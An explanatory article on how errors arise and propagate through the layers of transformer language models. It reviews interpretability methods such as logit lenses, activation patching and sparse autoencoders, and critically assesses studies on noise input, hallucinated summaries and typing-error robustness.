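# How errors propagate and become fluent through the layers of a transformer language model

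## How text is produced layer by layer and token by token, and how an error is traced

Most current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for computing the next. The text can be grammatical and consistent from one sentence to the next and still be false. Researchers call fluent output a hallucination when it is false or when the text it should be based on does not support it.

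*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026), a review that sets out in equations how these models work, describes hallucination as a drift that develops during generation. Training partly explains why the drift stays fluent. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the model gives a high probability to whatever token came next in trillions of tokens of existing text. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over every position in every document, and no term in the sum measures whether the text is true. Later training on human feedback changes which answers the model favours, but the model still generates them token by token.

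### Computing one token

The software first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 100,000 entries. The cuts can look odd. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside language models, gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is 4,096 long in Llama 3, according to Krishnamurthy. The vector represents the token as a whole, so the one for "apple" holds no direct record of the word's letters. This helps explain why language models have had trouble with spelling.

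This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the list of numbers held at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

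where h is the state of the residual stream and h′ is that state once attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Apply it from the first layer upward, and the state at any depth turns out to be the embedding plus everything that attention and MLPs have added since. A layer therefore has no way to delete what an earlier layer wrote. It can only add something that cancels it.

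Attention moves information between positions. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, while the architecture masks later positions. Attention turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, mixes the values in proportion to those weights, and adds the mixture to the residual stream. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector to a much greater length, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. Barez and colleagues describe retrieving facts as something MLPs "often" do.

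After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the state into one score for each entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest logit, and a high one spreads it out. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes a prediction at every position of the input, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, but a chat window shows only the finished text.

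### Four layers and one wrong word

In an invented example, a model has four layers and only two serious candidates for the next word, one right and one wrong. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so we can track the right word's logit minus the wrong word's. This gap starts at zero. The first layer adds 0.5 to it, and each of the other three subtracts 1.0.

| Layer | Adds to the gap | Gap so far | Chance of the right word if the computation ended here |
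|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 4 | −1.0 | −2.5 | 8% |

The final gap of −2.5 gives the wrong word a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2.5), or about 92%. If the software always picks the most likely token, it picks the wrong word every time. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it picks the right word about once in thirteen draws. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the wrong word's probability above 99%, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to 78%.

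Someone who sees only the output cannot tell that the first layer favoured the right word, because four layers that each added −0.625 would have produced the same probabilities. The wrong word also doesn't stand out in the text. If both candidates are city names, the sentence is equally grammatical with either.

The sum in this example simplifies a real technique, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call direct logit attribution in their graduate textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*. Because the final state is a sum of layer outputs, a researcher can pass each layer's output separately through the unembedding matrix to get that layer's share of a logit. The shares add up only if the researcher holds the normalisation fixed, and they count only what a layer writes directly. In the toy model, layer 3's input includes what layer 2 wrote. If the researcher removed layer 2's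 −1.0, layer 3 might well add something other than its own −1.0, so the gap need not end at −1.5.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks for the same pattern in real models, using character-counting tasks. It decodes the residual stream twice in each layer, just before attention and just before the MLP, to find where the model suppresses the correct answer.

### Early in the layers and early in the text

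"Early error" can mean a wrong state in an early layer, while the model is still computing a single token, or a wrong token early in the text. The two meanings are easy to confuse because in both cases the error may grow or fade during the many computations that follow. Unlike a wrong token, which anyone can see in the text, a wrong state is a pattern in a list of numbers and may never affect any word.

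Attention connects the two. In Krishnamurthy's formulation, the state at layer ℓ and position t is a function of the states one layer below, at position t and all the positions before it:

h(ℓ, t) = g(h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t))

Suppose the model produces a wrong token at position 10. The model converts the token to an embedding and passes it through all the layers, each of which produces a state at that position. When the model computes position 11, its second layer can draw on the first-layer state at position 10, its third layer on the second-layer state, and so on to the top. Every later position can draw on these states in the same way. Near the bottom they represent the word itself, and higher up they represent how the model has interpreted it.

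Software usually keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in memory instead of recomputing them. Recomputing them would give the same result, because the mask prevents later tokens from changing them. A state that went wrong at position 10 therefore stays wrong even if the following text resolves the confusion, and later positions can only outweigh it.

A wrong state in layer 20 at position 10 can directly influence only layers 21 and above, at position 10 and every later position. It can reach the lower layers only by changing which token is chosen, because that token becomes the next input. The input doesn't include the token's probability, so a word sampled at 92% has the same embedding as the same word sampled at 30%. Any trace that other tokens were nearly as likely remains in the states at the preceding position, where later attention may or may not pick it up.

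In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that a state stored at one position affected a word later in the text. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, they found activity representing the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed that activity and added a representation of "green" at the same position, the probabilities for the second line's last word changed. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they tried. The couplet contained no mistake, but a mistaken state could affect later words in the same way.

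Noise and bias can enter this process through the input, interference between concepts that share the same numbers, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, associations learned from the training data, and the random draw that selects each token. A model can treat input as meaningful even when it makes no sense to people. A wrong token can also lead to further false statements, an effect known as snowballing.

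### What the layers hold from bottom to top

A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents a recognisable concept. Lindsey and colleagues traced which features activate which others and found a rough order in most prompts. Features in the early layers represent particular words and other plain properties of the input, those in the middle layers are more abstract, and those in the late layers mainly promote or suppress particular output words.

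Their simplest case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, identified from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model completed the prompt with "Sacramento".

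The experiment tested whether the model uses an intermediate step. It also showed that one wrong intermediate state can be enough to produce a well-formed false sentence, because the later layers completed the wrong state as competently as they had completed the right one.

The order is only approximate. Some first-layer features act directly on the output, and one path runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues found several such paths in parallel in almost every prompt they examined, and some of them competed. A sound path may therefore outweigh a faulty one, or the reverse.

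The reliability of these findings depends on the tracing method, which analyzes a modified version of the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper, replaces the MLPs with a network of more readable features and traces the computation there. On an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement network predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues then add corrections for each prompt they study, which make the outputs match exactly but don't guarantee that the mechanisms match. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so their graphs show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Interventions on the original model, such as the California swap,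 are therefore stronger evidence than the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their examples come from that quarter.

### Reading a state with a lens

The logit lens needs less computation. It takes the state from a middle layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final state, which gives a ranking of next tokens at that depth. In the toy model, it would rank the right word above the wrong one after layer 1 and below it from layer 2 onward. Van Duijn and colleagues give an example for a real model, in which a token's jump from hundredth place to first at layer 14 suggests that this layer retrieved the fact.

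The logit lens often produces gibberish from early states because they are not yet in the format that the unembedding matrix expects. An alternative, the tuned lens, first passes each layer's state through a small learned transformation trained to match the model's final output. The choice of lens can reverse the finding. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that very frequent tokens dominate the early guesses under the tuned lens, while under the logit lens they are a minority and tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate. The paper attributes this difference to the logit lens's failure to decode early states, which is likely correct. But because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output, it may make the early layers look closer to that output than they are. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

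Such readings could help spot errors in advance if wrong answers settle at later layers than right ones. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tested this with the tuned lens. Wrong answers did tend to settle later, and 97% of the correlations across several datasets and five models were positive, but most were weak, with 80% of them below 0.3. On this evidence, the depth of commitment, which is the layer after which an answer is hard to reverse, is a poor sign of error by itself.

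The Jacobian lens covers later tokens as well as the next one. It estimates how a small change in a state at one position would alter the final-layer states at that position and all later ones, averaged over many prompts. Anthropic explains that, for each word in the vocabulary, the method finds the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word at some later point. This makes the lens suitable for tracing errors that appear late in the text. According to Barez and colleagues, it works best in the middle of the network, roughly between 38% and 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and works poorly for concepts that take several tokens to express.

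All these readings are correlational. A word that a lens recovers from layer 10 may have no effect on later layers, which may also use information that never appears as a top-ranked word.

### Changing a state by activation patching

To find out what causes an output, a researcher has to change something inside the model or its input and see whether the output changes. Activation patching does this by copying an internal state from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the target, replacing the state at one layer and one position with the state from the source run. If the model now produces "Paris", that state was enough to cause the difference between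 the two answers, but if it still produces "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

Their main demonstration also shows why reading a state with the logit lens is no substitute for moving it and checking the output. They moved the layer 20 state at the token "Tower". The logit lens ranked "France" first for that state and "Paris" only third, but the model predicted "Paris" once the state was in place.

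Researchers often express the result as a share of the lost probability that the patch restores:

effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Each P is the probability of the right answer: in the clean run, where the model succeeds, in the corrupted run, where it fails, and in the corrupted run after the patch. If these were 90%, 2% and 68%, the effect would be (68 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 0.75. To trace an error, researchers patch each layer and position in turn and note where restoring the clean state repairs the answer. This takes a separate run for every site, so they often use gradients to estimate the effects first and then measure them exactly at the promising sites.

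In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues say that patching supports "definitive causal claims", but a successful patch establishes a cause only for one pair of prompts in one model. Because many behaviours are produced by redundant pathways, a successful patch does not show that the state was necessary, and a patch without effect does not rule out that the site contributes. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, the set of interacting components that researchers identify as producing a behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour.

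### Separating features with sparse autoencoders

A patch moves a whole state, and a state holds many concepts at once. Under the superposition hypothesis, it holds more concepts than it has numbers, which is possible if the concepts' directions are nearly at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, the concepts interfere with each other. To use invented figures again, if two directions overlap by a tenth, a concept present at strength 10 along the first registers at strength 1 along the second, even if the second concept is absent. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models.

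A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for taking such a mixture apart. It is a separate small network that researchers train on a model's states. Its first half rewrites a state h as a long list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its second half rebuilds the state from that list as ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance. One common variant simply fixes the number of active features, usually somewhere between 32 and 150. People or other language models then name each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most.

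The method cannot guarantee that a feature's name describes it accurately. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for "starts with S" that may fail to activate on the word "short", because a narrower feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. An inactive feature is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is absent. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features, so an SAE provides one of several workable decompositions. Before attributing an error to a feature, a researcher should suppress the feature to see whether the error disappears, activate it elsewhere to see whether the error appears, and check that unrelated behaviour stays the same.

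All these tools are better at tracing errors that travel up through the layers than errors that travel along the text. Most methods for finding circuits explain one output token at a time, and Barez and colleagues say that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise. A simpler experiment can trace errors along the text without access to internal states. A researcher replaces a single token, lets the model continue from there, and compares the continuations.

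## Random and scrambled input that the model reads as meaningful

A transformer has no step that checks whether its input means anything, so it processes a string of random words just as it does a sentence. An error could begin with the input if the layers represent something that isn't there. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, looked for this in three small open models. They gave a vision model images of pure noise, shuffled the pieces of ordinary images and texts, and tested whether the features that an article activates in a language model predict how unfaithful the model's summary of it will be. They conclude that transformers impose familiar concepts on unstructured input, that they impose more of them as structure disappears, and that this is linked to hallucination. Much of the argument depends on how reliably a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can count and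 name concepts.

### A vision model that receives only noise

Images suit the first experiment because ones without content are easy to make by giving every pixel a random value. Suresh and colleagues made 1.3 million of them and ran them through a version of CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions. CLIP cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. This version has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. For each layer, the researchers trained an SAE with 49,152 features only on the states that the noise produced.

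The researchers used photographs only afterwards, to find out what the features stood for. They ran 50,000 labelled images from the ImageNet dataset through the model and took the 16 that activated each feature most. They counted a feature as pure if the labels of those 16 images were close in meaning. To measure this, they turned the labels into vectors with CLIP's text component and required an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

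The steering test was harder to pass. The researchers took 32 images that did not activate the feature and added the feature's direction to the residual stream, at a strength they had found by trial and error. The feature passed only if CLIP then assigned the feature's label to all 32 images.

They report that a very large share of the features passed the purity test. A smaller number, mostly from the early and middle layers, could also steer the model. One layer 3 feature responded to repetitive textures such as dishrags, which look rather like noise. By layer 6 there were features for furry dogs and for cheeseburgers, and layer 12 had one for elephants and one for jack-o'-lanterns.

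The SAE found directions along which the noise states differ from each other, but the names for those directions came from photographs. States can vary slightly along a direction across noise images and strongly across photographs of elephants, so the experiment does not establish that the model detected elephants in the noise. The test needs a comparison with randomly chosen directions, which might also look meaningful.

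Researchers have disagreed about this for over a decade. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that random directions in a trained vision network were as meaningful as the network's individual units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that single units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, matched most concepts better than random combinations of units did. Recent evidence gives reason for caution about SAEs on language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normally trained SAEs with SAEs whose key parts were held at or near random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72. Causal editing resembles the steering test. If something similar holds for CLIP, many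 random directions would pass both of Suresh and colleagues' tests.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a related control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They fed a trained language model random vectors in place of its token embeddings and asked another model to explain the resulting SAE features from the text. The explanations did little better than chance, as one would expect when the same word gets a different vector each time. This is compatible with the CLIP result, since Suresh and colleagues never tried to explain a feature by the noise that activated it, but it shows how much the names of the CLIP features depend on the photographs.

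### Overlap between separately trained SAEs

Suresh and colleagues also trained a second set of SAEs on the noise states from a different random starting point. They measured the overlap between the two sets' concepts with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared concepts divided by the total number of distinct concepts across both sets. It was 35% in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the later layers. In their interpretation, the early layers stay close to the input, the middle layers range widely over possible meanings, and the later layers narrow these to a few. They call the middle phase "conceptual wandering".

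This interpretation is hard to accept as it stands, because CLIP's parameters were fixed throughout and the same image produces the same states every time. The differences between the two sets of SAEs come from their training, so the low overlap cannot show that the model itself explores at random. It could show, more modestly, that the middle-layer states are harder to divide into a unique set of features.

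SAEs disagree on ordinary input as well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features recurred between SAEs trained on the same normal text, in one MLP of Llama 3 8B. To compare the figures we have to convert them. If two SAEs of equal size share a fraction s of their features, then

J = s / (2 − s)

so Jaccard values of 35%, 14% and 25% correspond to about 52%, 25% and 40% of each SAE's features. The two papers used different models and SAEs, so the comparison is rough, but the middle-layer figure is not far below what Paulo and Belrose found for text that made perfect sense.

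In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that don't recur across SAEs have little effect individually. Together they reflect a structure that does recur, but that different SAEs divide up differently. Overlap can therefore drop even if the underlying representation is stable.

### Shuffled images and shuffled text

For the second experiment, the researchers trained SAEs in the usual way, on states from natural images and ordinary web text. They then scrambled the input and counted the active features. They cut images into square tiles 28, 56 or 112 pixels wide and rearranged the tiles. For text, they shuffled chunks of 30, 10, 6 or 2 words, or single words.

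The language model was Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers. Its average counts rose sharply as the chunks got smaller:

| Layer | Ordinary text | 30-word chunks shuffled | Single words shuffled | Single words relative to ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 30.2 | 1.0 times |
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 31.6 | 1.4 times |
| 7 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 72.2 | 1.6 times |
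| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 149.0 | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 49.1 | 53.1 | 100.5 | 2.0 times |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 85.7 | 2.7 times |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 14.9 | 1.4 times |

Shuffling has little effect on the first three layers. That fits the rough order of features from the previous section, since early features mostly represent particular words and shuffling leaves the words intact. The rise starts at layer 4, once attention has been able to combine each word with its new neighbours. Shuffling chunks of 30 words changes little, presumably because most words keep their neighbours.

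The text results support a rise in the upper half of the network better than a peak in the middle. Suresh and colleagues locate the effect in the middle layers because the largest increase, 81 features, occurs at layer 9, but the model has only 12 layers. Relative to ordinary text, the largest increase is at layer 11.

The image results are weaker than the paper's phrase "steep increase" suggests. At layer 6, the feature count rises by 38 for the smallest tiles, from 966 to 1,004, or about 4%. In every other layer it changes by fewer than eight features, and in seven of the twelve layers by less than one.

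These SAEs also typically use close to a thousand features for a single state, which is sparse only compared with the 49,152 available. A state of 768 numbers can always be written as a combination of just 768 independent directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too many active features mixes the underlying concepts together instead of separating them. An increase of 38 features in such an SAE is therefore very weak evidence of how many concepts the model represents.

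Shuffling the tiles also creates real edges in the image, and the model could be responding to these as much as to the loss of meaning. This version of CLIP processes patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the edges of the shuffled tiles run through the patches. The edges cross all 49 patches with 28-pixel tiles, 33 with 56-pixel tiles and 13 with 112-pixel tiles. The corresponding increases at layer 6 are 38, 21 and 8 features.

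### More concepts, or a poor fit

A more general objection also applies to text. An SAE learns to describe the states in its training data with few features, but it isn't trained to do this for scrambled text. Suppose ordinary states nearly always point north or east, and the SAE has learned one direction for each. If a state points north-east, the SAE needs both features to describe it, so the count doubles even if the model represents only one thing with that state, because the SAE has no north-east direction.

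One check would be to compare how well the SAE rebuilds the states for ordinary and shuffled text. Suresh and colleagues report the fit only for ordinary text, where the Pythia SAEs account for 70–92% of the variation, depending on the layer. Even a good fit would be inconclusive, because an SAE can fit the states well and still miss most of the features that make them up. When Korznikov and colleagues built artificial states from 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of the four SAE types they tried recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation.

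The same five researchers have since moved some way towards this objection. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use the number of active features and the reconstruction error as two signs that an input is unlike the training data. They combine them in a single score for a state h:

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

As before, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and z_i is the strength of feature i. The new symbols are s, the median reconstruction error on the training data, and p_i, the share of training examples in which feature i is active. The first term measures how poor the reconstruction is. The second gives more weight to rare features. A feature active in half of all examples adds nothing, while one active in 1% of them adds 4.6 times its strength.

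They tested the score on a small version of GPT-2 trained only on simple, modern stories. The stories scored 527.9 on average, modern poems 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4. Both the number of active features and the reconstruction error went up. Shakespeare is structured but unfamiliar to such a model, so a rise in active features cannot by itself mean that the input has become less meaningful. Typing errors also raise the number of active features. The score was nearly the same with SAEs trained from different random starting points, which makes it more dependable than any list of individual features.

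The follow-up still describes the extra features as spurious concepts on which the model operates. Unfamiliar input may well both activate irrelevant concepts in the model and fit the SAE badly, and the counts don't distinguish between these effects. To tell them apart, someone would have to suppress the extra features while the model processes shuffled input and see whether the output changes. No independent group appears to have done this, or to have repeated the noise and shuffling experiments.

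### Predicting an unfaithful summary from the article

These activations are modestly linked to mistakes in the vision model. Suresh and colleagues tried to predict from the layer 6 count alone whether CLIP would mislabel an image. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct case, so guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 64.8% for natural images and 61.3% for shuffled ones.

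Their main test used ordinary text. They asked Gemma 2B-IT, a small instruction-following model from Google, to summarise 1,006 articles using only what each article contained. A second model, HHEM-2.1, compared each summary with its article and gave the summary a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The score measures whether the article supports the summary, so a true statement still counts against the summary if the article doesn't contain it.

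The researchers then recorded the highest activation of each of the 16,384 SAE features at any token of each article, before Gemma wrote anything. Since there were far more features than articles, they used partial least squares, a method that compresses the features into a few combined variables (here four) that vary with the score. They ran it ten times, each time testing it on a different tenth of the articles after fitting it to the rest.

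Layer 11 gave the best predictions, with an R² of 0.271, which means the squared errors were 27% smaller than those from always guessing the average score. The typical error, which is the square root, was only about 15% smaller. When the researchers predicted only whether a score was above or below the median, they were right 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

So the article contains some information about how badly the summary will go. It is much less certain that this reflects concepts the model imposes on the text. The articles were ordinary, readable prose, and some are harder to summarise than others. Features that represent their subject or style would then predict the score even if the model imposed no concepts on the text. Length could also matter, since a long article gives each feature more chances to reach a high value. Suresh and colleagues do not report how well length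 and topic alone predict the score, so it is unclear how much the features add.

At layer 18 the features did not predict the score above chance, and the researchers infer that later layers play little part in the process. But layer 18 is Gemma 2B's last, so its states at the article's tokens feed into no further layer and cannot influence the summary. Late layers could still introduce errors while Gemma generates the summary, a stage this experiment did not examine.

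The results on other tasks are mostly weaker. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the layer 11 features reached an AUC of 70.8%, and a method that compares the wording of several answers reached 68.9%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the features' AUC stayed near 60%, and layer 1 did about as well as layer 11. The model can add little to the input by layer 1, so most of that signal probably comes from the words of the question.

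CoQA is the closest of these tasks to summarising, because the model has to answer from a passage. On CoQA, the features reached only 53.9%, while comparing the wording of answers reached 66.4%. The comparison also favours the features, because partial least squares learns from labelled examples of errors and the other methods do not. But partial least squares makes its prediction before the model has produced any output.

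Later detectors based on SAEs do better. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports a score of 0.9286 on data like that used to develop it, about 10% above the earlier detector HaloScope. This is good evidence that SAE features can help detect hallucinations, though a feature can accompany an error without causing it.

### Suppressing ten features

Suresh and colleagues therefore intervened. They ranked the layer 11 features by their importance to the prediction, using

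VIP_j = √( d · Σ_c SS_c w_jc² / Σ_c SS_c )

where d is the number of features, w_jc is the weight of feature j in combined variable c, and SS_c is the amount of variation in the score that this variable explains. They set the ten highest-ranked features to zero while Gemma processed the article. To leave the rest of the state alone, they added back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Among the 252 articles with the worst summaries, the mean hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

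For example, Gemma's original summary of an article about care for older people in Wales included the claims that a review would finish by the end of 2023 and was the first of its kind. Neither claim was in the article. Suppressing the features made the summary more faithful, partly because it then made fewer claims. The new summary said only that the passage was about the review and named the commissioner in charge.

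Another summary had scored badly even though it invented no facts. It reduced the story of a teenager with a rare blood cancer to a remark about staying positive, and the suppressed version included the missing details. Some of the fall in the average score may therefore reflect improvements that have little to do with hallucination.

A larger problem is how the researchers chose the 252 articles. Any group picked for its high scores will tend to score lower on a second try. Running Gemma again would not show this, because at temperature 0 it produces the same summary every time. Suppression, however, changes the text, and each new text gets a new score. Suppose an article's summaries score 0.9 or 0.3 depending on small, irrelevant differences in the computation. The article enters the worst quarter only if it happened to score 0.9, so any disturbance lowers its expected score. With an average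 of 0.91 on a scale that stops at 1, scores also had very little room to rise.

The obvious control is to suppress ten other features, chosen at random from those about equally active, and see how far the score falls. The paper's appendix describes the procedure in detail but includes no such control. The paper also doesn't report how suppression affected the other 754 summaries, some of which may have got worse.

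Because the ranking formula squares the weights, a feature that goes with faithful summaries can rank as high as one that goes with unfaithful ones, and the appendix mentions no step that separates them. The fall of 0.19 shows that changing layer 11 while the model processes an article can affect what it writes afterwards, but not that these ten features caused the hallucinations.

Mila, the researchers' institute, described the result much more confidently. Its article *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them* presents the work as a method to "detect and eliminate hallucinations" and has a section headed "Ready for deployment". A mean score of 0.72 in the worst quarter is far from elimination. The article also describes the noise images as concepts that "the LLM" imagines, but that experiment used CLIP, which does not generate text.

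The 2026 follow-up includes another attempt to correct features, this time with Llama 3.1 8B and passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. The researchers trained small additions to the model's attention layers so that the features at layer 19 moved towards their average values for the clean passages. The share of questions that the model answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the garbled passages and from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean ones. The gap between the two, the part attributable to the noise, narrowed by only about one percentage point.

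## Typing errors and small disturbances that fade or grow with depth

Typing errors damage a text far less than shuffling does. A person can easily read "Jhon has tweve apples", but the model receives different tokens than it would for the correct spelling, because a misspelt word is usually missing from the vocabulary and the tokenizer splits it into unfamiliar pieces. The states at every layer then differ as well. This difference may shrink through the layers, or it may grow until it changes the answer.

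In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of corrupted text layer by layer in five open models. They corrupted problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, in six ways: typing errors, the letter confusions of scanned text (OCR noise), misplaced spaces, switched capitals, speech-like substitutions, and homophones such as "there" for "their". Homophones replaced 20% of words, and the other corruptions affected 5–10% of characters. Corrupting even 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words.

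### How far the states move apart

At each layer ℓ, the researchers averaged the states of all the tokens, once for the clean problem and once for the corrupted one, and compared the two averages:

D(ℓ) = 1 − cos(h̄_clean(ℓ), h̄_noisy(ℓ))

The divergence D is 0 when the averages point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Averaging gets round the fact that a misspelt problem often has more tokens than the clean one, so its positions no longer match up. The share of the initial divergence that has gone by the last layer is

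recovery = (D(0) − D(last)) / D(0)

A model that starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.04 has therefore absorbed 60%. Four of the six corruptions gave these recoveries:

| Model | Typing errors | OCR noise | Speech-like | Homophones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) | 39.5% | 60.0% | 34.5% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34.5% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% |
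| Mistral-7B | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 39.8% |

Across all six corruptions, Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B absorbed between 21% and 60% of the early divergence. Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B absorbed almost none, except with homophones. Homophones may be an exception because they are ordinary words with ordinary tokens, so the model only has to infer from context which word belongs.

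"Almost none" may understate what happens in these three models. Labiosa and colleagues describe the models' divergence as growing with depth, and if it ends above its starting value, the formula gives a negative recovery. Several reported values are exactly 0.0%, which suggests that the researchers set negative values to zero.

The other measure does capture growth, by dividing the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers by that in the shallowest third. In Qwen2.5 this ratio was 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion, and it rose with size for every kind of corruption. In Llama it rose from 2.08 at 1 billion to 5.29 at 8 billion. Two families are too few for a general rule. The 14-billion version of Qwen2.5 also has 48 layers, against 28 in the 7-billion version, so differences have more layers in which to build up. The ratio can also rise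 because the early layers diverge less, even if the late ones diverge no more.

### Why early repairs work when failures show up late

Labiosa and colleagues used activation patching, one layer at a time, to find out which layers matter for the answer. They tested it on problems that a model solved when clean and failed when corrupted. In Phi-3.5, which has 32 layers, patching at layers 1–8 rescued most answers, and the benefit was gone by layer 18. In Llama-3, patching worked best at layer 1. In Qwen2.5-14B, patches in the lower and middle thirds of the layers rescued more than 70% of the failures on average, compared with 42% for patches in the top third. Random noise patched in as a control also rescued about 20%. The method couldn't reliably show which layers matter in the other models, because even patching all their layers at once left a third or more of the failures.

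In Phi-3.5, problems that the model failed because of the corruption diverged no more than problems it still solved, at least through layer 14. A gap between the two groups opened in layers 20–27 and was widest in layers 28–32, at 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for most corruptions. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen failure diverges more than a randomly chosen success only 64% of the time.

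Early divergence mostly reflects how much the spelling changed, so a typing error in a person's name may move the early states as much as one in the word "twelve". The error in "twelve" affects the answer only once later layers have worked out the quantities, and by then a repair has to undo much more. Restoring a clean state at layer 2 gives the 30 layers above it something correct to work from. Restoring one at layer 28 doesn't change the lower layers' states or the damaged keys and values they hold for the problem's tokens, which each new token reads as the model writes out its solution. This explanation follows from the architecture, but no experiment has isolated it.

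Labiosa and colleagues also found that, across layers, patching helped least where the states diverged most, with correlations of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3. Neighbouring layers are so alike that each correlation is based on the equivalent of three to five independent observations. A negative correlation is almost inevitable in Llama-3, because divergence grows with depth while the benefit of patching falls. It is harder to explain in Phi-3.5, where divergence is supposed to be highest in the early layers. The two findings can both be true if the early peak lasts only about one layer and divergence then slowly rises again.

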